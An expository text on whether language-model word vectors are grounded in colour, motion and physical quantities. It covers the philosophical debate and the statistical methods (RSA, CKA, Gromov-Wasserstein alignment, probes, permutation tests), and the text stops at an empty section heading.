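# Probing whether language models are grounded in colour, motion and physical properties of the world

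## What it means for a word to be grounded

A language model is a program trained to predict words in text. People learn the word "red" at least partly by looking at red things, but a model trained only on text may process millions of sentences about fire engines, ripe tomatoes and stop signs without receiving a picture of any of them. It can still finish the phrase "as red as a" sensibly. The problem of grounding is whether the model's "red" has any connection with the colour, and what kind of connection text could supply.

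A word is grounded when it is connected to what it refers to outside language. This definition is loose because researchers use the term for several kinds of connection, some much easier to establish than others. Much of the disagreement over language models arises because one side denies a strong connection while the other asserts a weak one. Researchers also test grounding experimentally by comparing a model's internal representation of a word such as "red", "roll" or "heavy" with a measurement of what the word refers to. Both the disagreement and the experiments depend on what that internal representation is.

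### How text becomes vectors

A model represents a word by a list of numbers, its word vector or embedding. The numbers come from the word's neighbours. "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", the linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, and Word2Vec, a method from 2013, turned the slogan into arithmetic. In its basic form it gives each word *w* a vector v_w, gives each possible neighbour *c* a second vector u_c, and estimates the probability of finding *c* near *w* as

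P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products; the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The numbers start out random, and training on the text adjusts them so that the neighbours that actually occur get higher probabilities. Since *w* enters the formula only through v_w, a vector that works well for one word works equally well for any other word with the same neighbours. "Crimson" and "scarlet" both appear near "robe" and "lips", so their vectors end up close together, even though the procedure uses no information about light.

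Word2Vec and similar methods such as GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector, or list of numbers, that is the same in every sentence. "Orange" has the same vector whether it means the fruit or the colour.

Later models, from BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) to current chatbots, compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word. The model cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. This lookup is layer 0, the input embedding, and it ignores the rest of the sentence. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, its successive processing steps. At each layer a mechanism known as attention mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector, and further arithmetic transforms the result. What comes out is the token's hidden state at that layer. "Orange" in "she peeled an orange" and in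 "she painted the door orange" starts from the same vector and drifts apart as the layers take in "peeled" or "painted". A model with twelve layers therefore offers thirteen vectors for one occurrence of one word, and an experimenter has to choose among them. (Models of the GPT type draw only on the words that come before. In "red apple", their hidden state for "red" contains nothing about the apple.)

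One can picture each of these vectors as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Most of what follows concerns the distances between points, which often mean something to a human reader, although individual dimensions rarely do.

### Three claims

Calling a word grounded may mean that the word is causally connected to its referents, that the relations among words mirror the relations among things, or that the model uses these mirrored relations when it answers. One of these can be true without another. A barcode is causally connected to a product, for example, but similar barcodes do not mark similar products. A map of an imaginary island might happen to match a real island that the mapmaker never heard of.

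The oldest version of the problem concerns the causal tie. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could have meaning for the system itself, when all the meaning seems to come from the people who read its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. This is very hard for an adult with a first language, though cryptologists have deciphered dead languages from little more by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language. His solution was to connect symbols to the senses. To tell two horses apart, a system would need "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of what objects project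 onto the sense organs. To name a horse, it would need "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that separate horses from everything else. Names of such categories could then be combined into descriptions, so that a learner who can recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a sentence.

In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad still separates direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through verbal description. He also separates a Turing test of conversation alone from one that requires a robot to interact with objects as well.

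The claim of matching structure is weaker. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes such a match as a relation-preserving map, which means one can assign internal states to external things so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern among the things. For example, red is more similar to orange than to green. The structures match if the vector for "red" is also closer to the vector for "orange" than to the vector for "green", and the same holds across many colours.

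Such matches can be easy to find. If we can freely choose which objects to pair and which relations to compare, we can match almost any collection of objects to any other of the same size, a problem philosophers trace to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Max Newman. Experimenters remove much of that freedom by deciding in advance that the word "red" goes with the colour red and how to measure distance, which makes a close match unlikely to arise by chance. But they pair words with colours using their own knowledge of English, so a sceptic about reference can still ask whether anything in the model makes that pairing.

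Williams argues that a match counts as representation only if the system exploits it, so that success at some task depends on how good the match is. His standard example is the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain where certain cells fire at particular places and cells for adjacent places excite one another strongly. On several models of route-planning, the rat's brain runs through these connections to find a short path to a goal, and it would find worse paths if the connections matched the layout of the places less well. The corresponding claim about a language model would be that it uses the colour-like arrangement of its vectors to answer questions about colours. Alternatively, the match may be a coincidence, or the vectors may match the way people use colour words, which happens to match the colours, and the model's success may depend on the pattern of word use alone.

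The available tests differ in which of these claims they can support. Comparing distances between words with distances between colours can support only the claim of matching structure. The same is true of a probe, a simple model trained to predict a measured property from the vectors, because its success shows that the vectors contain the information but not whether the language model ever uses it. Questioning the model shows that it can produce right answers, but not how it produces them. To support the claim of use, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by shifting the hidden state for "red" towards orange and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

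Measurements on a finished model cannot establish a causal tie between a word and what it refers to, because that tie depends on how the model acquired its vectors and on which theory of reference one accepts.

### The octopus

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or pixels, and meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to evoke. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. Because a language model's training data contain only expressions, they conclude that the model has no way to learn the relation, and that more text would not help.

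Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies very well. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. The octopus manages small talk smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it can only return the kind of phrase B used on similar occasions, because it has never encountered a coconut or a rope and could not pick one out from a row of objects. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail here. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

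The prediction in the story, that a learner trained on form alone will eventually make a mistake that exposes its lack of understanding, has held up poorly. Already in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The principle behind the story doesn't depend on that prediction. Intuitively, even an octopus that never made a mistake would have no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts, and A would still be the only one finding meaning in the messages.

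Bender and Koller also give a simpler example, which is closer to the experiments. A model is trained on English text and a huge number of photographs, then shown a picture of dogs and asked how many are jumping. They consider the question clearly unfair, because nothing in the training data connects the words with the pictures.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, whom Williams cites among those who answer the octopus thought experiment by matching structure, thinks this case can be solved. People talk about a fairly stable world, so the statistics of their talk reflect some of its structure. If the words and the things are arranged similarly enough, there will be one best way to match the two arrangements, and that match will pair words with referents without anyone supplying a pair. Søgaard imagines a radio tuned to a talk station and fitted with a language-learning module and a one-pixel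 camera. It learns from the talk that "violet" and "purple" appear in similar contexts, and that "yellow" and "turquoise" do so less. It gets colours from the camera, then fits the two arrangements together. This method fails if the colour words are equally spaced around a sphere, because the arrangements would then fit together in many orientations and "red" could be matched with green as well as with red. The argument therefore works only if colours are arranged asymmetrically and text preserves that asymmetry.

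The argument also needs the camera, because the radio alone provides one arrangement and nothing to match it with. If the argument is sound, it supports the claim that text can contain enough structure to determine which word goes with which thing, once there is some access to the things. That is more than Bender and Koller allow, but it doesn't seem to establish reference for a model that has only had text.

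The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five connections that the literature calls grounding. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it stands for. Sensorimotor grounding links it to representations of sight, touch or movement, relational grounding links it to other words, and epistemic grounding links it to a store of facts. Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four connect representations only to each other. In their view, matching structure may contribute but is not enough, because too many mutually coherent networks of representations are possible, and something must pick out the one that fits our world.

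*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by Coelho Mollo and Millière, sets two conditions for grounding. An internal state must carry information about a thing in the world through some causal chain, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They hold that language models can meet both. For the causal condition, they note that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because a chain of testimony connects them to it, and text connects a model to it in the same way. For the selection condition, they point to fine-tuning, the further training in which people's ratings reward accurate answers. This training preserves internal states because they help the model get the world right. On their account, a sense organ or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In a Brains Blog post about the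 final version of the paper, they concede that models differ substantially from biological organisms in depending completely on human go-betweens.

Critics have challenged both conditions. Williams doubts that words carry the required information, since people so often talk about coconuts when none are present, or about ones that never existed. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the condition about the history of selection. It argues that training on text selects for states that track which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards what people believe. The objection has some force, because if every rater shared a false belief about uranium, training would reward the falsehood. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) states the sceptical view more bluntly, claiming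 that models learn patterns in human language about the world rather than patterns in the world.

Others think the chain of testimony is enough by itself. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two such arguments. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings a model learns from have a history of being used to refer to things, and Koch argues that a model's use of a name can inherit its referent much as a schoolchild's use of "Napoleon" does. Rhee accepts the inheritance but adds that it explains little about the machine. There is still no account of how a word's many associations become numbers that influence an answer, and Rhee allows models only a derivative reference, mediated by language.

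Some accounts of meaning do not require reference at all. On the internalist view, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews and Piantadosi and Hill have applied to language models, a word's meaning lies in its role among other representations. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably concludes that the verdict on the octopus depends on which definition of meaning is used.

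Experiments on vectors will not settle all of this dispute, and they test Søgaard's position more than Bender and Koller's. Bender and Koller already grant that vectors capture similarity of meaning, which they regard as a weak reflection of meaning, so a good match between colour words and colours would not refute their principle. Søgaard's argument depends on such a match, because without one the two cannot be overlaid.

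### Why colour, motion and measurable quantities

For most words, there is no obvious thing to compare the word's vector with. The relations of "and" to other expressions arguably make up its whole meaning. "Justice" has a use outside language, but the only way to find out how close it is to "mercy" is to ask people, whose answers draw on the same linguistic experience that produced the text.

Colours, movements and physical quantities can be measured without relying on text. Colour scientists used what observers see to build CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates perceived difference. A camera or a simulator can record the position and rotation of a rolling or sliding object over time. Rulers measure length, and scales measure weight. Each domain also has its own structure, which the vectors may or may not match. Colours form a solid with similar shades close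 together, weights lie along a line, and movements unfold in time.

A match is far from guaranteed, because writers do not describe the world evenly. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so hardly anyone bothers to write it down. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this tendency to record the unusual and omit the obvious. The opposite difficulty is that text contains many measurements, even though they were made independently of it, so a model may have seen the weight of an elephant or the numerical code for crimson as a string of digits in its training data.

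## Comparing word vectors with a physical measurement

To test whether colour words are arranged like colours, an experimenter represents each colour as a reference point measured outside language and as a vector from the model, then scores how well the two arrangements agree. Several choices in this procedure can change the score a lot even when the model stays the same. Researchers have developed the procedure most fully for colour. The procedure for motion or weight differs mainly in the reference points.

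### A reference with a meaningful distance

Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). Distances between such triples are a poor reference, because equal steps in the amounts do not look equally large. CIELAB gives each colour three other coordinates. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The second coordinate, a, runs from green at the negative end to red at the positive end, and b runs from blue to yellow in the same way. Greys lie near zero on both. In its simplest version the difference between two colours, ΔE, is the straight-line distance:

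ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

According to *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), a ΔE of about 2.3 is just noticeable under controlled conditions. Most experiments use later corrections of the ΔE formula, which give somewhat different numbers but rest on the same idea.

To place a word such as "green" in CIELAB, experimenters use the Munsell chart, a set of 330 colour samples, or chips, that covers the range people can see. For the Color Lexicon of American English (2014), Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown asked 51 people to name every chip with a single word of their own choosing, and collected 122 different words. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues used these answers to give each word a centre, the average CIELAB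 position of the chips that people called by that name. They dropped words with fewer than 100 uses, since a centre based on only a few answers would be unreliable, and had 18 words left. A centre is a crude summary because it doesn't record how large a region of the chart the word covers, and the region for "green" is large.

CIELAB is also only a model of what people see, and it is more reliable for small colour differences than for large ones. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) asked 426 people with normal colour vision to rate how different two colours looked, with pairs drawn from a set of 93. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the CIELAB distances. A language model that reproduced these average ratings perfectly would therefore score only 0.71 against CIELAB, so a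 score of 1 is the wrong standard for judging how well a model matches human perception.

### Choosing the vector

A static embedding such as fastText has one vector per word. In a model that computes hidden states, a word's vector depends on the surrounding text, so the experimenter has to choose that text. Abdou and colleagues tried three options on BERT and two similar models.

The simplest method is to give the model the word alone. This takes little compute, but the single word "red" is a strange input for a model trained on sentences. The scores for isolated words varied so much from layer to layer that they averaged near zero for two of the three models, even though some layers scored well.

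Another option is to sample sentences that contain the word from web text and average the word's hidden states across them. The average then reflects how people use the word, including in names such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". However, the vectors for "red" and "green" are then averaged over different sentences, and part of the distance between them may come from differences in those sentences.

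Fixed templates remove differences in context between colour words. Abdou and colleagues wrote three, "the skirt is red", "I have a red skirt" and "the red skirt is there", and filled them with 122 objects that plausibly come in many colours. With 18 colour words, this makes 6,588 sentences, or 366 for each word. Every colour word appears in the same 366 settings, so only the word itself can account for a difference between two colours' average vectors. Templates are better for comparing colours with one another, while sampled sentences are better for finding out what ordinary usage contributes. GPT-type models draw only on earlier words, so the object can influence their hidden state for "red" only in the template that ends with the colour word.

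The model may also split a word into several tokens, and a colour name like "garden's darkest night", which occurs in one of the datasets that Loyola and colleagues used, always has several. The usual ways to get a single vector are to average over the tokens, take the largest value in each dimension, or keep only the last token, which in a GPT-type model is the only one with access to the whole phrase. Loyola and colleagues compared the three methods on five models. Averages and maxima gave similar results, but the effect of using the last token was erratic. It lowered the best alignment score of Mistral-7B from 0.22 to 0.04 but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.19 to 0.23, so testing the last token on only one of these models could have been misleading.

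The last choice is the layer. Mistral-7B has 33, counting the input embedding. Researchers usually compute the score at every layer, then either show all the scores or report only the best layer. Reporting only the best layer creates a statistical problem.

### Four colours by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain activity with computer models, even though no point in a brain scan corresponds to a particular unit of a model. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the method measures the distances between each system's responses to the same set of stimuli, then compares the two tables of distances. It can therefore compare a colour space of three dimensions with a language model's space of a thousand.

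Four pure colours on a computer screen are enough to illustrate the comparison. Their approximate CIELAB coordinates are red (53, 80, 67), orange (75, 24, 79), yellow (97, −22, 94) and blue (32, 79, −108). Red and orange differ by 22, 56 and 12 on the three coordinates, so the distance between them is √(484 + 3136 + 144) ≈ 61. The word distances in the table are invented for the example.

| Pair | CIELAB distance | Word distance (invented) |
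|---|---|---|
| orange–yellow | 53 | 0.30 |
| red–orange | 61 | 0.35 |
| red–yellow | 114 | 0.25 |
| red–blue | 176 | 0.20 |
| orange–blue | 200 | 0.45 |
| yellow–blue | 235 | 0.40 |

Kendall's tau takes two rows at a time and checks whether both columns put them in the same order. Orange–yellow is closer than red–orange in both columns, so those rows agree. Orange–yellow is also closer than red–blue in CIELAB, 53 against 176, but the words are farther apart, 0.30 against 0.20, so those rows disagree. Six rows make 15 comparisons. Nine agree and six disagree, and

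tau = (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20

Half of the disagreements involve red–blue. The example gives this pair a small distance because vectors learned from real text might do the same. "Red" and "blue" often occur together, in descriptions of flags, team colours and political maps, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, however different the colours look. If the invented distance were 0.38 instead of 0.20, the three disagreements would become agreements and tau would rise to 0.60. A model can therefore have plenty of information about colour and still get a low tau, because the distance between two word vectors combines all the differences between the words, and colour may be a small part of that.

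Tau depends only on the order of the distances. Any strictly increasing rescaling, such as taking the square root of every word distance, leaves it at exactly 0.20. Abdou and colleagues convert a CIELAB distance d into a similarity of exp(−0.001 d²), on the theory that beyond a certain point colours just look different and more distance adds nothing. With the distances in the table, orange–yellow would get a similarity of 0.06, red–orange 0.02, and the other four pairs almost zero. Tau would stay the same because the conversion doesn't change which of two pairs is closer.

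RSA with a rank correlation is therefore a good choice when the order of the measured distances is more reliable than their size, as with CIELAB over long distances. The drawback is that a small error can lower the score as much as a large one. Orange–blue and yellow–blue are in the wrong order by only 0.05, but they lower the score as much as orange–yellow and red–blue do.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two word vectors. Abdou and colleagues use the correlation between their entries, while many others use the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating the whole space leaves cosines unchanged but can change correlations, so cosine seems the safer default for a space whose individual axes rarely mean anything.

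### Keeping the sizes: CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) popularised it for comparing neural networks with each other, and it works equally well when one side of the comparison is a colour space.

For n items, let K be the n × n table of similarities between word vectors and L the corresponding table for colours. In linear CKA, the similarity of two items is the dot product of their vectors. In the radial basis function (RBF) version it is exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical items and fades towards zero with distance d, quickly if σ is small. The next step centres both tables, so that every row and every column adds up to zero. In matrix notation this means multiplying on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix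 and 11ᵀ a matrix of ones. Then

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) )

The trace tr(KHLH) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centred tables, and the denominator divides out their overall size. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and it equals 1 when one is a multiple of the other.

Rotating a space or enlarging it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it along one direction does not. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a score unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value to all representations with at least as many dimensions as items, provided the items' vectors are linearly independent. For eighteen colour words in the 1,024 dimensions of a large BERT, such a score would be the same for the trained model as for random numbers.

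CKA and RSA are closely related. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) draws on a result that connects linear kernels with centred tables of squared distances, so we can compute linear CKA for the four colours without inventing any vectors. We square the distances in each column of the table above, arrange them as 4 × 4 tables, centre the tables and take their cosine, which gives 0.77. CKA falls to 0.75 if we replace each word distance by its square root, and to 0.72 if we instead add 1 to each word distance. Tau stays at 0.20 in both cases.

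We can't compare the CKA of 0.77 directly with the tau of 0.20, because the two measures have different chance levels. Averaged over every way of matching the four word vectors to the four colours, tau is zero and CKA is 0.50. The chance level of CKA also depends on the data.

CKA is useful when the sizes of the distances are meaningful and there are many items. The RBF version with a small σ emphasises close neighbours, which suits CIELAB because it is more reliable over short distances, but this version needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested CKA on image models and found that most versions gave stable values with ten images from each of 1,000 classes, while the narrowest RBF kernel needed more. Lists of colour words are rarely that long. Loyola and colleagues used the RBF version with σ set to the median distance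 and did not try other values.

### Matching the spaces without labels

RSA and CKA both require the experimenter to specify which word goes with which colour, such as "red" with red. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment doesn't use these pairings. It takes two unlabelled tables of distances and searches for the pairing of items that best matches the distances. This is close to the task of Søgaard's radio with its one-pixel camera. The study of the 18 colour words, which Søgaard co-authored, used labelled comparisons instead.

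In the form that Kawakita and colleagues use, the procedure minimises

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the distance between items i and j in one space, and D′_kl is the distance between items k and l in the other. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Γ_ik is the weight of the match between item i and item k. The sum grows when a close pair in one space is matched to a distant pair in the other. The experimenter looks at the items' names only after finding the best Γ, then calculates the matching rate, which is the share of items whose largest weight falls on their own counterpart.

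Finding the best Γ is hard because the search can get stuck in an assignment that no small change improves. Kawakita and colleagues add a term that smooths the problem, run the search 500 times with random starts and different amounts of smoothing, and keep the run with the lowest GWD. A poor matching rate might still mean that the search missed the best Γ.

The test is also far stricter than a correlation. People's ratings and CIELAB distances correlated at 0.71, but in the same data the alignment matched only 4 of the 93 colours correctly, where chance would give one. Ratings by people with red-green colour blindness correlated at 0.57 with those of people with normal colour vision, and the alignment matched 7.5 per cent of the colours correctly. A correlation can be high merely because both tables separate the reds from the blues, even if the order within each group differs.

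The four-colour example has 24 possible one-to-one pairings of colours with words. The pairing with the least mismatch matches red with "yellow", orange with "red", yellow with "blue" and blue with "orange". All four matches are wrong, even though tau for the correct pairing is positive.

Unlabelled alignment is the right test for Søgaard's claim that structure alone could determine which word goes with which thing, because it is so strict. For most other purposes it is too coarse, since matching "crimson" to scarlet counts as much of a miss as matching it to green.

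### Fitting a map

All three methods compare whole spaces, so whatever else the word vectors encode gets into the distances. A probe can pick out the part that concerns colour. Abdou and colleagues put the word vectors in a matrix X and the CIELAB coordinates in a matrix Y with three columns, and look for the weights W that minimise

‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖₁

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, known as the lasso, adds up the absolute values of all the weights, and the larger α is, the more weights end up at zero. A penalty like this is needed because an unrestricted linear map with 1,024 numbers to combine can reproduce any 18 colours perfectly, even random ones.

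The score must also come from items that played no part in the fitting. One divides the items into, say, six groups, fits the map on five, predicts the sixth, and repeats this until every group has been left out once. The explained variance is then

R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

where yᵢ is the true position, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average colour. Perfect predictions give 1. Guessing the average colour every time gives 0, and a map that does worse than this gets a negative score.

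A high score on held-out items can still mislead if the probe itself is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they created a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

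A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe did almost as well on the real tags, with 97.2 per cent, but reached only 71.2 per cent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second was more selective, 31.4 against 26.0. This is apparently because the word is easier to identify from the first layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still defines selectivity the same way.

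*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that the best possible performer on them is a pure memoriser, which has little in common with what a probe should do with language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe learned random tags with 74 per cent accuracy. It looked like the worst probe in the comparison when measured by selectivity, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

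For colour, there is a more specific difficulty with what the experimenter shuffles. Abdou and colleagues fit their map on Munsell chips, representing each chip by an average of the vectors of the words people used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. For the control, they swap the CIELAB coordinates among the chips at random. But dozens of chips share the name "green", and if some of them are in the fitted groups and others in the held-out one, the map can learn where "green" chips tend to lie and apply this to the rest. Eighteen random vectors, one per word, would probably allow that too, because the mixture of names already indicates roughly where a chip belongs. The shuffle destroys this link along with everything else, so the control score drops and selectivity is high. High selectivity here shows that the map has found some real connection between names and chips, but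 not that the vector for "orange" lies between those for "red" and "yellow".

A stricter version holds out whole words. Researchers fit the map on 17 colour words and use it to predict the position of the eighteenth. Memorising the 17 doesn't help, so the prediction can succeed only if their positions carry information about the new word. The test is hard with so few words, and a single badly placed colour can greatly worsen the average.

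A probe is better than RSA or CKA when the property may occupy only a small part of the space, as colour probably does. It is too lenient a test for claims about the overall arrangement of the words, because it can rescale or ignore any dimension to make the colours fit.

### What chance can produce

A score means little until one knows what unrelated data would have scored. The permutation test finds out by breaking the link between words and colours while keeping everything else. One leaves the colours in place, shuffles which word vector goes with which colour, computes the score again, and repeats this K times. In the version of Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the p-value is

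p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing) / (K + 1)

If 9 of 999 shuffles do as well as the real pairing, p is 0.01. The shuffling has to move whole words because the distances between them are not independent. Eighteen words have 153 distances between them, and moving one word changes 17 of those. Shuffling the distances individually would treat them as independent and make weak results look strong.

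Of the 24 possible pairings for the four colours, twelve, including the correct one, have a tau of 0.20 or more, so p is 0.5 and the example provides no evidence of a match. The highest tau, 0.73, belongs to the same all-wrong pairing that Gromov-Wasserstein alignment selects. Even if the correct pairing had a tau of 1, p could not have been lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. Each colour is involved in half of the six distances, which is why changing the red–blue distance alone could triple the score. In a set of 18 words, each word is involved in only one ninth of the distances, but leaving out one odd colour may still change the result visibly.

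CKA has the additional problem that its chance level rises as items get fewer or vectors get longer. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the linear CKA of two sets of random numbers, with N items and P₁ and P₂ dimensions:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √( (P₁² + (N+1)P₁) · (P₂² + (N+1)P₂) )

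With a 1,024-dimensional model and a three-dimensional colour space, this comes to 0.37 for 18 items, 0.08 for 330 and about 0.01 for several thousand. A CKA of 0.3 could therefore be impressive for 330 items but meaningless for 18. Murphy and colleagues also compared image models with brain recordings and found that shuffling the recordings hardly lowered the score. The same effect probably influences the colour data of Loyola and colleagues. At the last layer of Mistral-7B, they found a CKA of 0.05 with up to 1,000 English descriptions and 0.10 with random subsets of 122. They used the subsets for a fair comparison with a Munsell set of the same size, and much of the Munsell set's apparent advantage disappeared.

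A corrected version, debiased CKA, ranges from −1 to 1 and stayed near zero for random and shuffled data in tests by Murphy and colleagues. However, Xiong and colleagues proved that no estimate of CKA from a limited sample is free of bias, and they recommend a related distance that can be estimated without bias.

Choosing the best layer also inflates scores, because the highest of 33 scores will usually be better than a typical one even if the model's vectors have nothing to do with colour. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same selection to the shuffled data. For each shuffle, they compute the score at every layer and keep the highest, and the real maximum has to exceed those maxima. When they applied such corrections to earlier reports that larger image and language models become more alike, most of the increase in agreement on CKA and similar overall measures disappeared,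 but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

Another complaint is that CKA is too sensitive to some changes in the vectors. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a set of vectors and an exact copy, moving a single vector in the copy far enough away reduces the CKA between the two to a low value, close to zero if the set is large. They also raised and lowered CKA in trained networks while hardly changing the networks' behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicating some of the features or scaling them unequally changes raw CKA. A few dimensions with very large values can therefore dominate the dot products, and some researchers now take precautions. For example, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) clips feature values at the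 95th percentile and scales every vector to the same length before computing debiased CKA.

Loyola and colleagues reply that most of these criticisms come from comparisons between networks and may not apply to a fixed reference such as CIELAB. This is only partly convincing, because the formula is the same whatever L contains, so a stray word vector or a short list of colours distorts the score just as much. Their other precautions are more useful. They report a rank correlation alongside CKA and use the values only to compare layers. They also ran the procedure with the CIELAB coordinates in place of the word vectors, which gave a high score, as it should, and with shuffled data, which gave a score near zero.

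## Colour words and colour space

### Eighteen words in three models

Much of the work on colour in language models starts from an experiment by Abdou and colleagues. They compared the CIELAB positions of 18 colour words, including "green", "lavender", "olive" and "maroon", with the arrangement of the words' vectors in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models of similar design trained only on text. The table gives Kendall's tau for the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets.

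| Model | Word alone | Sampled sentences | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.26 (0.20) | 0.24 (0.19) |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.19 (0.14) |
| ELECTRA | 0.13 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.19) | 0.23 (0.16) |

A tau of 0.24 means that the vectors and CIELAB put about 62 per cent of pairs of distances in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected for unrelated data. The match is modest but probably real, because none of the correlations was significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colour positions among the words.

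The highest score in the table, RoBERTa's 0.33 on isolated words, is the least convincing. Its layers averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the best layer may have scored that high by chance. The scores for words in sentences don't have this problem, because the averages across layers are between 0.14 and 0.20.

Context seems to contribute little. The static embedding fastText scored 0.23, about as much as the best layers of the three models. Abdou and colleagues also tried plain co-occurrence statistics, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than their separate frequencies predict:

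PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Three versions of this count scored 0.11, 0.14 and 0.17, and only the last was significantly above zero. So the language models beat the raw counts, but they had no clear advantage over fastText.

The agreement is also coarse. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of "violet" include "purple", "lavender", "pink" and "orange", and the farthest words include "aqua", "olive", "black" and "gray". Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement about the order within such groups, so the vectors don't reliably indicate, for example, which purple is closest to pink.

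Larger models did somewhat better. With the templates, four smaller versions of BERT scored 0.08, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.16, from smallest to largest, against 0.24 for the BERT used in the main experiment. Abdou and colleagues describe this as a progressive increase, which is fair overall, although the third model scored slightly below the second. With only 18 colour words, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

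Each word's tau varied with how people use the word in a large sample of web text. Words that appear with only a few others, as "red" does in "Red Army", matched their colours less well. Words that modify many different nouns matched better, as did words that occur more often as adjectives directly attached to a noun. A plausible explanation is that when a word can describe almost any object, its vector reflects less about each particular object and more about the colour.

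Words that occur more often in statements such as "the banana is yellow" didn't match their colours any better. This negative result is more surprising, because such statements assert facts about the world and so seem to be the best source of colour information in text. Again, 18 words may be too few to detect an effect.

### The map from words to chips

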